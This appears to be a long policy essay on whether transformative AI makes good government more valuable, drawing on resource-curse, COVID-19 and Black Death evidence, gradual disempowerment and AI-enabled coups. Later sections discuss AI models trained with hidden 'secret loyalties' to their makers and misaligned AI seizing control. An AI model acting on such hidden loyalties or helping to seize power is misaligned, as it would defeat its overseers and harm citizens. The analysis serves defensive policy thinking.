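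Influence can also be hard to see. Under China's Ming dynasty, senior secretaries drafted replies to official papers and the emperor approved them. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to ministers who approve text written by AI. Whoever writes the draft chooses which options appear in it. Busy people tend to accept the draft because rejecting it means writing an alternative. They still take the blame if the decision turns out badly.

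Human aides already draft most of what ministers sign, so part of this problem is centuries old. But aides in different ministries have different opinions and compete with each other. If every ministry used the same two or three models, one bias could affect the whole government at once, and no rival department would have a reason to notice it.

AI could weaken or strengthen oversight. Vaintrob warns that growing reliance on AI could make it harder for a government to oversee the companies that supply it, and that whichever part of government adopts AI first could gain power over the others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make government both more capable and more accountable. AI could translate technical rules into plain language, reveal the assumptions behind a decision, and make it easier for courts, Congress and the public to examine what agencies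 do. The paper also proposes a detailed file on each government AI system for auditors to inspect.

Whether AI can supply the missing competence depends largely on whether overseers get AI as good as what the people they oversee are using. A legislature with old software and few technical staff would struggle to question an executive that used the latest models. Buying such models for the legislature is institutional work that somebody has to do early.

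### Adopting AI late and in a hurry

Vaintrob argues that if these dangers lead governments to adopt AI slowly, the result could be worse. After a serious cyberattack or another conspicuous failure, politicians might demand rapid automation. Agencies would have little time to test systems or build their own, and the available AI would be more capable and therefore more dangerous to deploy badly. If fewer companies were making the best models by then, the government would also have less bargaining power. An agency that had started earlier could have learned from small mistakes.

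That is persuasive for low-risk uses such as summarising documents, but less so for decisions about benefits or arrests, where early mistakes hurt people. Vaintrob acknowledges that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with AI and eager to automate more than they can handle. They might also become reluctant to regulate it if restrictions would disrupt their own work.

Agencies are already adopting some AI hastily, even without a crisis. Federal rules require them to describe the safeguards on high-impact AI systems, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information, which more enthusiasm for AI would not have fixed.

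Vaintrob prefers measures that would help whether adoption is fast or slow, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement, organising data and building the capacity to test AI systems. In case the government remains slow, Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could join it in an emergency. Those teams would still need security clearances, contracts and access to old computer systems, so the government would have to arrange much of this in advance.

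### What AI can and cannot replace

AI can probably replace a large part of administrative capacity, including research, drafting, translation, routine casework and much of the search for fraud and error. The trials measured small gains, but they tested old models as assistants to people doing their usual jobs. Systems that complete whole tasks could do far more. Reforms that mainly teach officials these skills should therefore be valued much less for the years after such systems arrive, but only in offices that can use the systems.

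Being good at a task doesn't give an AI system legal authority. An AI system might identify every tax evader in a country, but someone needs the legal right to see their bank records, demand payment and seize property if they refuse. A parliament could give an AI system some of these powers, but it would then have to decide how people could appeal and who would answer for mistakes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that well-designed systems can leave responsibility with individual officials. That responsibility would be a formality unless the officials had enough time and knowledge to disagree with the system.

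AI also can't make politicians want to use it well. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology. A minister who ignores economists can also ignore an AI economist, or ask for one that supports the minister's existing views.

Legitimacy and trust depend on what citizens accept. Only 16% of Americans say they trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and Brookings reports that satisfaction with public services strongly affects such trust. AI could therefore build some trust indirectly by improving services, but it can also destroy trust. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped to accuse families falsely of benefit fraud, and the resulting scandal contributed to the fall of the government. The families needed officials who would listen to them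 and courts that would overrule the tax authority, and a more accurate algorithm would not have given them a right to either.

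## The case that good institutions become more valuable

If AI cannot supply legal authority, political will or public trust, each country will have to meet AI with whatever it already has of them. This suggests an argument opposite to the one for giving up on institutions:

1. Large shocks have different results in differently governed societies.
2. Transformative AI will be a large shock.
3. The quality of government that counts is the quality in place when the shock hits.
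4. So the coming shock raises the value of each improvement that people make beforehand.

Premise 1 is plausible but too weak to support the conclusion. Well-governed countries do better than badly governed ones in most ordinary years, so we would expect them to do better in a crisis too. Good institutions become more valuable in a crisis only if it widens that gap.

### The gap has to widen

A simple equation separates the two ideas:

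outcome = a + b(shock) + c(institutions) + d(shock × institutions)

Here *a* is how a badly governed country fares in ordinary times, and *b* is what the shock does to it. *c* is the benefit of good institutions in ordinary times, and *d* is how much the shock adds to that benefit. One more unit of institutional quality is therefore worth *c* + *d*(shock), and the argument is that *d* is positive.

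Suppose a badly governed country scores 50 out of 100 for well-being in ordinary times and a well-governed one scores 60. A shock then pushes the first country down to 40. If the second falls to 50, the gap is still 10 points, so d is zero. If it rises to 70, the gap grows to 30 points and d is 20. If it also falls to 40, the shock has eliminated the advantage of good government and d is −10. AI that gave every government equally good advisers could also narrow the gap, though with both countries scoring higher.

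A positive d would not necessarily change which reform to fund first. With the unadjusted weights, rule-of-law reform had to do 2.6 times as much good as expert hiring to make up for arriving later. A shock that doubled the value of both would leave that ratio unchanged. The shock favours rule-of-law reform only if d is larger for that reform than for expert hiring.

### Resource windfalls

Oil, diamonds and other raw materials have brought wealth to both well and badly governed countries, so economists can compare the results. Norway was one of Europe's poorest countries in 1900 and grew rich on timber, fish, hydroelectric power and later oil. Nigeria has gained much less from its oil. AI could also give governments a large income that depends little on their citizens' work, though the comparison with raw materials has limits.

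Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, explain the difference with a model in which entrepreneurs either run businesses or specialise in grabbing resource income, for example through corruption. Let λ be the amount of that income each producer gets, divided by the amount each grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything. If it is 1, specialising in grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone chooses to produce when

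λ ≥ R / (R + P)

where R is the resource income and P is the total profit from production if all the entrepreneurs run businesses. If P is 100 and R is 25, λ has to be at least 0.2. If R is 300, λ has to be at least 0.75, so a bigger windfall demands better institutions.

Below the threshold of institutional quality, extra resource income makes the country poorer. It draws people out of business and into grabbing, which shrinks the market for the remaining businesses and leads still more people to grab. Better institutions raise national income up to the threshold but not beyond it. A larger windfall therefore increases the number of countries that would gain from improving their institutions, and the argument about AI depends on a similar effect.

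To test the model, Mehlum and colleagues compared average growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by the share of raw-material exports in national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated that

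effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

In a country where raw-material exports made up 20% of national income, resources reduced growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year if institutional quality was 0.5, but did no harm if it was 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries reached that level, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. In the same country, raising institutional quality by 0.1 would add about 0.3 points of growth a year through the interaction between institutional quality and resource exports (coefficient 15.40), or roughly 8% more income after 25 years.

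The estimate of c was slightly negative and not statistically significant, which would suggest that good institutions help growth only where there are resources to grab. That would suit the argument about AI well, but the estimate probably understates the ordinary benefit of good institutions, because the regression holds investment constant and attracting investment is one of the main ways they help an economy. In a simpler regression without investment or the interaction term, institutional quality had a significant positive effect.

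The threshold of 0.93 is also imprecise. When the researchers counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the interaction nearly doubled and the implied threshold fell to about 0.60. When they left out Africa, the interaction shrank to 11.01 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The ratings of institutions also date from the 1980s, well into the period of growth they are supposed to explain, so they are poor evidence of how good institutions were when a windfall arrived.

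### Do bad institutions create the dependence?

Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) raise a more basic objection in *The resource curse revisited and revised*. The share of raw-material exports in national income measures how much a country depends on raw materials, which may have little to do with how much it has in the ground. Countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and go on depending on raw materials, as The Broker's *The resource curse hype* explains. Dependence and slow growth would then occur together even if resources did no harm. In the working-paper version of Brunnschweiler and Bulte's paper, dependence had no effect on growth, while having more resources increased it.

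Other economists then found similar faults in the objection. *The Pungent Smell of “Red Herrings”* (2010) points out that the World Bank's measure of underground wealth is proportional to current income from extraction, so it too depends on how the economy is doing. The paper also reports an error in Brunnschweiler and Bulte's data.

Economists often deal with reverse causation by finding an "instrument", something that affects growth only through institutions. Mehlum and colleagues cite other economists who used latitude and the share of people speaking a European language as instruments and found that the interaction remained strong. When those economists used death rates among early European settlers instead, the sample shrank and some of the estimates lost significance. Latitude is a questionable instrument because it could affect growth in other ways, such as through disease and farming.

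Much of this dispute concerns b, the average effect of resources. The coefficient d, which measures how much that effect improves with better institutions, could be positive even if resources helped every country. But if the measure of the shock partly reflects bad institutions, the estimate of d is unreliable too. Windfalls probably do more good where corruption and expropriation are under control, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show precisely how much more.

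The shock can also change the institutions. According to Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), countries with weak institutions suffer a "double resource curse" if resource income makes those institutions worse. A small initial advantage would then grow. But Brunnschweiler and Bulte found in a working paper that having more resources improved institutions, which would let some weak countries catch up.

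### What the pandemic rewarded

Covid-19 offers a more direct test, because no country would have had any infections without the virus. This means a and c are zero when the outcome is infections, so any difference institutions made to the number of people infected is the interaction.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and deaths per infection for factors such as age and body weight. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05.

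In this test, two measures of state capacity, government effectiveness and state fragility, had no statistically significant relationship with infections or with deaths per infection. Nor did electoral democracy. Indices of pandemic preparedness, the best-known of which ranked the United States first in 2019, also failed to predict the results. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness and health care but kept both infections and deaths per infection low.

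Greater trust in government, greater trust between people, and less government corruption were each associated with fewer COVID-19 infections. If these relationships are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. Neither kind of trust predicted deaths per infection.

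In Drumm's factor analysis, the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness and control of corruption belonged to the same factor, but only corruption was clearly related to infections during the pandemic. Someone who expects AI to resemble the pandemic therefore has more reason to fight corruption than to improve administration in general.

But Bollyky and colleagues may have underestimated the role of capacity. Capable states are mostly rich, so adjusting infections for income before comparing countries could have removed some of capacity's effect. Trust may also be partly a result of good government, since people trust one another less in countries with more corruption and inequality. And the researchers warn that their study was not designed to identify causes. The factors in their first adjustment left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained, and trust accounted for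 only part of that.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness. Well-prepared countries find more of their cases, which can make them look worse. High-income countries reported about 28% of their estimated infections, while sub-Saharan Africa reported less than 0.5%. Preparedness made no clear difference to the number of reported cases. But when unreported infections were included in the estimates, a country that scored 10% higher on the Global Health Security Index had 13.5% fewer infections 100 days after its first reported case, and 9.1% fewer after 300 days.

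A 10% higher score on the part of the index that covers government effectiveness, social conditions and trust in health advice was associated with 19% fewer infections at 100 days, compared with 5% fewer for the part about detecting disease. This supports the case for general institution building more strongly than anything in Bollyky and colleagues' results, although it doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

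Under-reporting cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both teams used the same research institute's estimates, which already corrected for it. They studied different periods and adjusted for income differently. One of Ledesma's colleagues also works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. Where countries kept poor records, both teams had to rely heavily on a statistical model of how many people caught the virus. The evidence from the pandemic therefore leaves d uncertain for state capacity, and probably positive for trust and control of corruption.

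### The Black Death and the end of serfdom

Acemoglu and Robinson (2012) argue in *Why Nations Fail* that small differences between institutions can have very large consequences when a major event upsets a society's balance of power. They call such an event a "critical juncture".

When the Black Death reached Europe in the 1340s, peasants in both the west and the east of the continent owed their lords unpaid work. The plague killed so many people that labour became scarce, and the survivors could demand better terms. In England, the tenants of Eynsham Abbey threatened to leave and won a new agreement. In 1351 the government tried to hold wages at their old level and imprison workers who left their employers early. It failed, and compulsory labour gradually disappeared.

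In eastern Europe, lords had somewhat larger estates and were better organised, while towns were weaker. Scarce labour gave these lords a stronger reason to tie peasants to the land, and they had the power to do it. In Mecklenburg, now in eastern Germany, workers owed a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500 but three days a week by 1600.

If this account is right, a slightly better balance of power in 1346 was enormously valuable. But the account depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the plague was about equally severe in both regions. If fewer people died in the east, labour there would have been less scarce and peasants would have had less bargaining power, whatever their institutions. The difference in outcomes could then have come from the difference in the plague's severity.

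Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, using pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so a sudden loss of half the population should have left less cereal pollen in the mud. They found that farming declined sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and Italy, but continued or grew in much of central and eastern Europe, including Poland.

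This seriously weakens the comparison between west and east but does not completely refute it. Ireland and Spain also had regions where farming did not decline, so the division was not simply between west and east. There was also too little suitable pollen data from central and northern England, which is part of Acemoglu and Robinson's main western example. The timing raises further doubt, because serfdom in the east became much harsher after 1500, when western Europe began to buy large amounts of eastern grain. This second shock came about 150 years after the first.

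Even on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, English peasants benefited because the state could not enforce its own wage law, not because it was capable. Their gains depended on their power against their lords, which the plague had increased, whereas AI could reduce workers' bargaining power.

The lesson would also have been hard to apply at the time, because nobody in 1346 knew that the size of estates and the strength of towns would matter so much. Acemoglu and Robinson stress the role of luck too. They argue that England's later path to parliamentary government depended on the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588, which owed a good deal to bad weather. If results depend that much on chance, reformers can improve the odds of a good outcome but cannot be sure that a particular improvement will help.

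### Building institutions after the shock begins

Premise 3 is partly a claim about speed. English peasants had decades after the plague to use the labour shortage to win their freedom, so they did not need all their rights beforehand. During the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, people built trust within months. Bollyky and colleagues describe how Liberian communities celebrated survivors and trained young people, pastors and imams to look for infected patients in each household. In Sierra Leone, local teams persuaded more people to accept vaccine trials.

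Covid-19 gives the premise some support, because preparedness was most strongly related to infections in the first 100 days, as we would expect if unprepared countries learned as they went along. Governments will have time to learn in the same way if AI transforms society over 20 years, but if the most important changes take a few months, they will have to rely mostly on the courts, officials and habits of trust they already have. Short timelines don't necessarily mean that governments will lack time to learn, since AI could arrive soon and still take a long time to spread.

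### Resilience in a long competition

The examples so far predate AI, but in a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Jackson expects frequent "normal accidents", a term from Charles Perrow's work on complex technology. When many parts of a system interact quickly, some combinations of failures are impossible to foresee, so accidents happen even with good safety equipment. AI agents connected to power grids, banks and supply chains could produce many such accidents.

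Most discussion of AI competition is about who will develop the most advanced systems first. Jackson argues that this is only the start of a longer race over who gains the most from AI over time, after subtracting the damage it does. A country that limits the damage better could overtake one that got the technology first. Jackson gives the example of a runner-up in the first race that suffers 5% less damage than the winner.

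How long overtaking takes depends heavily on how much damage AI does. Let B be the yearly benefit for each country, C the winner's yearly cost and T the winner's head start in years. The runner-up draws level after

years = T × (B − 0.95C) / 0.05C

Suppose AI's yearly benefit, B, is 100 and the head start is two years. If AI's yearly damage to the winner is 90, the runner-up catches up in about six and a half years. If the damage is 50, catching up takes 42 years, and if it is 20, it takes 162. Small differences in resilience therefore decide the competition only if AI does almost as much harm as good.

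Jackson also considers a world where the harm slightly exceeds the benefit. With a cost of 103, the winner loses 3 a year, while the runner-up gains about 2. Once the cost passes about 105, both lose money every year, and a 5% advantage only slows the losses.

By this reasoning, resilience has no value if AI does no damage, and its value rises as the damage grows. Jackson therefore assumes that AI does some damage (a positive d). Because the numbers are invented, they aren't evidence that better-governed countries would have lower costs, but they do show why a government that cares mainly about beating its rivals might still pay for resilience. Jackson finds that American and Chinese AI strategies include measures to manage risk but don't treat them as an important source of national advantage.

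Many of Jackson's proposals are specific. Infrastructure operators would keep ways to run their systems without AI. Data centres would be able to shut down one customer's dangerous system without cutting off everyone else. Local emergency services would check whether they have the legal power to order such a shutdown, and practise for AI failures. A country could do much of this without reforming its civil service or courts, so even a strong argument for resilience only partly supports building institutions in general.

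National resilience also has limits when accidents spread across borders. A well-run country could contain its own AI systems and still lose its communications because of a failure in another country. Preparation would reduce the damage, but how much it helped would depend partly on how well other countries governed their AI.

### Shocks that overwhelm every institution

Jackson focuses on outcomes between extinction and radical abundance, but accepts that both extremes are possible. At either extreme, d could be close to zero. If misaligned AI took control of the world, people in Denmark would probably fare no better than people in Somalia. If AI made everyone rich and safe whatever their governments did, good institutions would make little difference.

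If one country gained a decisive lead, the quality of its courts and government could matter far more than the quality of any other country's. An average value of d for all countries would hide this.

The equation cannot be right for the largest shocks, because it makes institutions more important as shocks grow, without limit. Institutions are more like a sea wall, which does nothing on a calm day, prevents a great deal of damage in a flood close to its own height, and makes little difference in a flood far above it.

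This means that a reform can gain value from AI even if there is a substantial chance that AI will make it useless. Let r be the probability that AI overwhelms all institutions, and p the probability that it causes a large but manageable disruption. In the remaining cases, AI changes little and the reform keeps its ordinary value. If a manageable disruption multiplies that value by m, the prospect of AI makes the reform more valuable overall when

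p × (m − 1) > r

With a 60% chance of manageable disruption and a 30% chance of being overwhelmed, m has to be more than 1.5. If those chances are reversed, m has to be more than 3. Someone who is almost certain that AI will overwhelm everything would need an implausibly large m. The calculation assumes the reform is ready in time, so a slow reform needs a larger m.

There is little evidence for estimating m. The study of Covid-19 covered 177 countries but only one pandemic, and laboratories that made little difference in that pandemic might matter a great deal in another. The growth regressions cover one 25-year period, and the Black Death was a single catastrophe that may not have struck east and west equally. Transformative AI might also be able to do the work of the officials, judges and voters who have to respond to it, which none of these earlier shocks could.

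## Whether democratic checks would hold once AI replaces human labour

English peasants gained bargaining power after the Black Death because their lords could not do without them. AI could have the opposite effect if it can do the work of farmhands, clerks, soldiers and tax inspectors. Those people would have less to bargain with, and some would no longer be in a position to refuse an order. Courts and elections that reformers strengthen in 2027 might therefore see a country safely through the arrival of transformative AI but no longer restrain those in power ten years later.

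The value of slow reform depends heavily on whether democratic checks hold once AI replaces human labour. Rule-of-law reform had a timing value of 35% without a leverage adjustment. That value falls to 5% if courts stop restraining the powerful after 2036, and to 20% if they keep half their force.

### What rulers need from the people they rule

A president who refuses to leave office fails if enough officials and soldiers decline to carry out unlawful orders. Everyone can see from the constitution which orders are unlawful, but the constitution can't physically remove the president.

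*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting is only the visible part of people's influence over the state, and that the larger part may come from the state's need for their work. This need is easy to overlook because no state has ever functioned without human workers. Governments need workers to tax, officials to run ministries and soldiers to fight, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. These needs gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, since a modern economy needs educated workers and a mass army needs motivated recruits. Governments also rely on most people paying taxes and obeying laws without constant coercion.

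Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If it treats the groups they come from too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an ancient example of technology changing this dependence. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. AI weapons could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

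### How AI could end the dependence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which ministries adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and because rival countries are adopting it. This requires neither a coup nor a rebellious AI. Rulers have a further reason to favour AI officials, which, if they work as intended, don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on principle.

At first, people may be pleased with results such as less crime and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens find the law harder to understand, and protests lose their force because the state can predict and pre-empt them. Once most tax revenue comes from AI profits, a government also loses less by ignoring its voters.

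Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that builds an engineering school today can expect to tax the engineers, but if AI does the engineering, the school is only an expense. They call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil states. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because AI won't run out and can replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

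Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide as large a share elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But Norway is one of the world's best-governed democracies, so revenue alone is a poor test.

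Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped production. Strikes cannot stop production in factories without workers, and AI surveillance makes revolts harder to organise. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases help to quell it.

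Carvalho also explains how the state might lose its income. A rich family that owns a car factory sells cars, then spends the profits on food, clothes, cooks and cleaners. The state can tax the company, the wages and the purchases. If the factory instead makes robots that grow the family's food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages left to tax. The state would then struggle to pay everyone a basic income at the same time as the rich lost their reason to support one. Carvalho presents all this as a worst case and accepts that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom.

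### How much of this the evidence supports

The argument shows that rulers would have weaker reasons to serve their citizens, but votes could still give them a strong one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet Carvalho thinks it would be politically impossible to dismantle American Social Security, which pays most of them. Drago and Laine's second reason for looking after people can therefore outlast the first. The comparison is limited because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and pensioners' children include soldiers and tax officials. Nobody has seen how well votes protect a population in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

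Oil states provide some evidence about what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided the damage. This favours building institutions early, as does less certain evidence on resource windfalls and growth. But Norway, an oil-rich democracy, still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army and police. The evidence from oil therefore bears on whether a democracy can survive when the state needs its taxpayers less, but not on what happens when soldiers lose the power to refuse orders.

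People's ability to revolt may protect them more than the state's need for their taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year, so neither government needed healthy taxpayers. Each country also had a single autocrat throughout that period. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea only reduced infant deaths from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute Oman's generosity largely to its ruler's fear of revolt. If they are right, AI police that made revolt hopeless could remove the protection people still have when the state doesn't need their taxes.

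It is also unclear how quickly the decline would happen. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly and that economic incentives shape them mainly in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues write that investment in education and the rule of law took about two generations to help produce democracies in South Korea and Taiwan. If the reverse process took as long, people would have decades to find new ways of restraining the state. But democratic checks have recently weakened much faster than countries built them, and a leader could replace a police force long before a country's political culture changed.

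In a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they also assume AI keeps improving while people lose power. That assumption could fail, because a country whose schools, courts and public finances were collapsing might struggle to keep its chip factories and power stations running. If AI progress stalled, workers would regain some bargaining power. Carvalho expects no surge of growth in the worst case and thinks GDP could even shrink. But such a collapse would be a very harmful way for people to regain power, and a government that already had obedient AI police would not need them to improve.

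### Seizing power during the transition

Even if democratic checks eventually decay, they could be extremely valuable during the transition to transformative AI. A small group might use AI to seize power within months, while courts, legislatures and human officials could still stop it. Researchers at Forethought identify three developments that would make such a coup easier, and existing institutions are much better prepared for some than for others.

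The most visible risk is a workforce of AI systems loyal to the head of an institution. A president could automate the army, the police and the ministries with systems that follow even illegal presidential orders. Most democracies already have checks on this, including laws on who commands the armed forces, courts that can hear challenges, a legislature that controls spending, and the human officials who have not yet been replaced.

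AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company, or a spy who had broken into it, might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. The model could then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. Courts and legislatures can do little about a loyalty nobody has detected. Preventing this would require outside experts who could inspect how a company trained its models, security good enough to prevent tampering, and employees who could safely report what they saw. Governments have much less experience vetting software for divided loyalties than vetting people.

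A third danger is that only a few people can use the best systems. They might be able to design weapons, break into computers and plan a campaign far better than anyone trying to stop them. Competition law and legislative oversight of secret programmes are both relevant, but neither was designed for a lead that might become decisive within a year. Giving the legislature, the courts and several independent organisations access to equally capable systems would protect better against this. These dangers can also combine, for instance if a president and the head of an AI company worked together.

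All three reduce the number of people a plotter needs. Traditional coups need many collaborators, any of whom might refuse or talk. A coup that relies on AI carries an extra risk for everyone, including the plotters. They would have to trust AI systems with weapons and authority while removing the people who could supervise those systems, which would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power.

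### Why one attempt could matter for decades

Dictatorships often fall because the army changes sides, the ruling group splits or crowds become too large to suppress. A regime with AI forces would be less exposed to all three. It might also survive the ruler's death, because the systems enforcing its rules would not age or retire. A regime that seized power could therefore last much longer than past dictatorships.

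Preventing a seizure keeps several centres of power in existence, so people can correct bad early decisions about AI. But it doesn't stop the next leader from trying. Let h be the yearly risk of a seizure during a transition of T years, and k the yearly risk over the N years that follow. Then

chance of avoiding a seizure = (1 − h)^T × (1 − k)^N

Suppose the risk is 5% a year during a three-year transition and 0.5% a year for the next 30 years. The total risk over the transition is then about 14%, less than the 19% that one Forethought estimator's guesses implied for the United States if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027. The chance of getting through all 33 years is about 74%. If stronger checks halve the risk during the transition, it rises to 80%.

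Now suppose the yearly risk stays at 5% throughout. The chance of getting through is only 18%, and halving the risk in the first three years raises it to 20%. The same improvement in checks adds six percentage points in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The numbers are invented, but in this example checks that work for only three years raise the chance of getting through by four times as much if something else keeps the following decades safe. The case for protecting the transition therefore depends partly on the risk of later decay.

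### An executive that replaces the people who could refuse

Imagine a president who is about to lose a crucial vote and orders the arrest of 30 opposition legislators on invented charges. Suppose the arrests need the cooperation of 20 people, including prosecutors, police commanders and the staff who run the detention centre. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, any one refusal stops the plan and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is

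0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If AI systems that always obey hold 15 of those posts, only five people can refuse, and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. If AI holds every post, success is certain. These percentages aren't predictions, because real people influence one another, and a president can dismiss those who refuse and look for replacements. But replacing a person with an obedient system still removes one way the plan could fail.

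Gradual disempowerment explains how the 15 posts might become automated. An earlier government could have automated each of them for a good reason, such as cutting costs, working faster or reducing corruption, without intending to make it easier to arrest legislators. The coup comes later, when a president notices that hardly anyone is left to object. It can succeed even if democratic checks haven't decayed completely, because the president needs to control only the posts that matter for one order.

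**Courts** could declare the arrests unlawful and order the legislators' release. With AI to help them read the files, judges might do so within hours. But a person or machine still has to open the cells, and the ruling has no effect if the detention centre's systems accept commands only from the president. The crucial vote may also be over before the court sits. Courts could be more useful earlier, by hearing challenges to the automation itself or forcing the government to disclose how a system works, as a court did with facial recognition in Buenos Aires.

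The legislature could prohibit the automation of certain posts, hire its own technical inspectors and demand records of every order. Its control of spending would be less useful than it is now, because a president needs money every year to pay thousands of police officers but might run a cheap AI force on funds from another budget. Funding human officials also doesn't guarantee that they keep their jobs, as the US administration showed recently when it cut staff whom Congress had funded. A law would have to say which posts people must hold and what happens to an order if those posts are empty.

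Procurement rules apply before the government has the system, when it is easiest to change. A contract could bar any single office from rewriting the system's instructions, and it could require secure records to be sent to the courts and the legislature. It could also require independent tests of how the system responds to unlawful orders, which could help uncover secret loyalties. But the executive usually writes procurement rules and can often waive them for national security. A supplier that insists on limits can also lose the government as a customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The most important requirements would therefore have to be in a statute.

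**AI systems required to obey the law** come closest to replacing the officials' power to refuse. Suppose copies of one such model hold the 15 posts, and the model has a 95% chance of refusing to help with the arrests. The plan's chance of success falls to 0.05 × 59%, or about 3%, lower than with 20 people.

But the copies would all make the same decision. If the president deceived the model or secretly changed its instructions, all 15 would fail together and the chance would return to 59%. Dividing the posts between models from two companies would reduce the chance to about 0.15% if their failures were independent, though similarly built models may well fail in similar ways.

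It is also hard to specify what the model should obey. The president's lawyers would insist that the charges were genuine and that emergency powers covered the arrests. A system running a detention centre might be unable to check either claim. It would need a rule for whose interpretation of the law counts and what to do until a court has decided, such as detaining nobody without a judge's warrant. That rule would fail if the president had already filled the courts with loyal judges.

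AI that always obeys the law can also do harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use discretion when enforcing the law. That lets some of them apply a cruel law leniently, while a perfectly obedient system would enforce it against everyone. Programming AI to disobey laws it considers unjust would be riskier still, since its makers would be deciding which laws it obeys.

### Which checks depend on human labour

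Democratic checks depend on people in different ways, as the arrests show, so it is too simple to ask whether democracy as a whole would survive. Some checks work because people can withhold their labour. Others require people only to vote or judge, but somebody must still carry out the result.

| Check | Why it works now | If AI can replace the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers and the state lose output | Loses nearly all its force |
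| Need for income tax | Governments gain when workers prosper | Weakens as AI provides more revenue |
| Refusal by officials and soldiers | Orders need their cooperation | Survives in posts that people still hold |
| Mass protest | Police may be too few, or unwilling to attack | Weakens if AI systems do the policing |
| Elections | Officials stop obeying the loser | Voting survives, but something must enforce the result |
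| Courts | Officials carry out rulings | Judging survives, but government systems must obey rulings |
| Divided control of government AI | Little used so far | Needs no mass workforce, only separate bodies that can each block misuse |

Reforms to elections and courts before the transition would have to include ways to ensure that machines carry out their decisions. A better way of choosing judges would still help, but much less so if the police relied on AI systems that did not follow court rulings.

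Regional governments, competing AI companies and opposing parties could all restrain a president without employing many people. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on divisions within the elite, or on a faction that sympathises with them. But rivalry between powerful groups protects ordinary citizens only if at least one group needs public support, for example to win elections. Otherwise the groups could agree to divide power among themselves.

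### Early commitments

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Carvalho wants governments to act while nobody yet knows who will gain most from AI. But by the time the winners want to break an early agreement, they may control the systems that enforce it. So a promise to respect the courts is weaker than an arrangement in which police systems won't act without a court's approval. Even that arrangement can fail if the executive can buy a second set of systems without that restriction.

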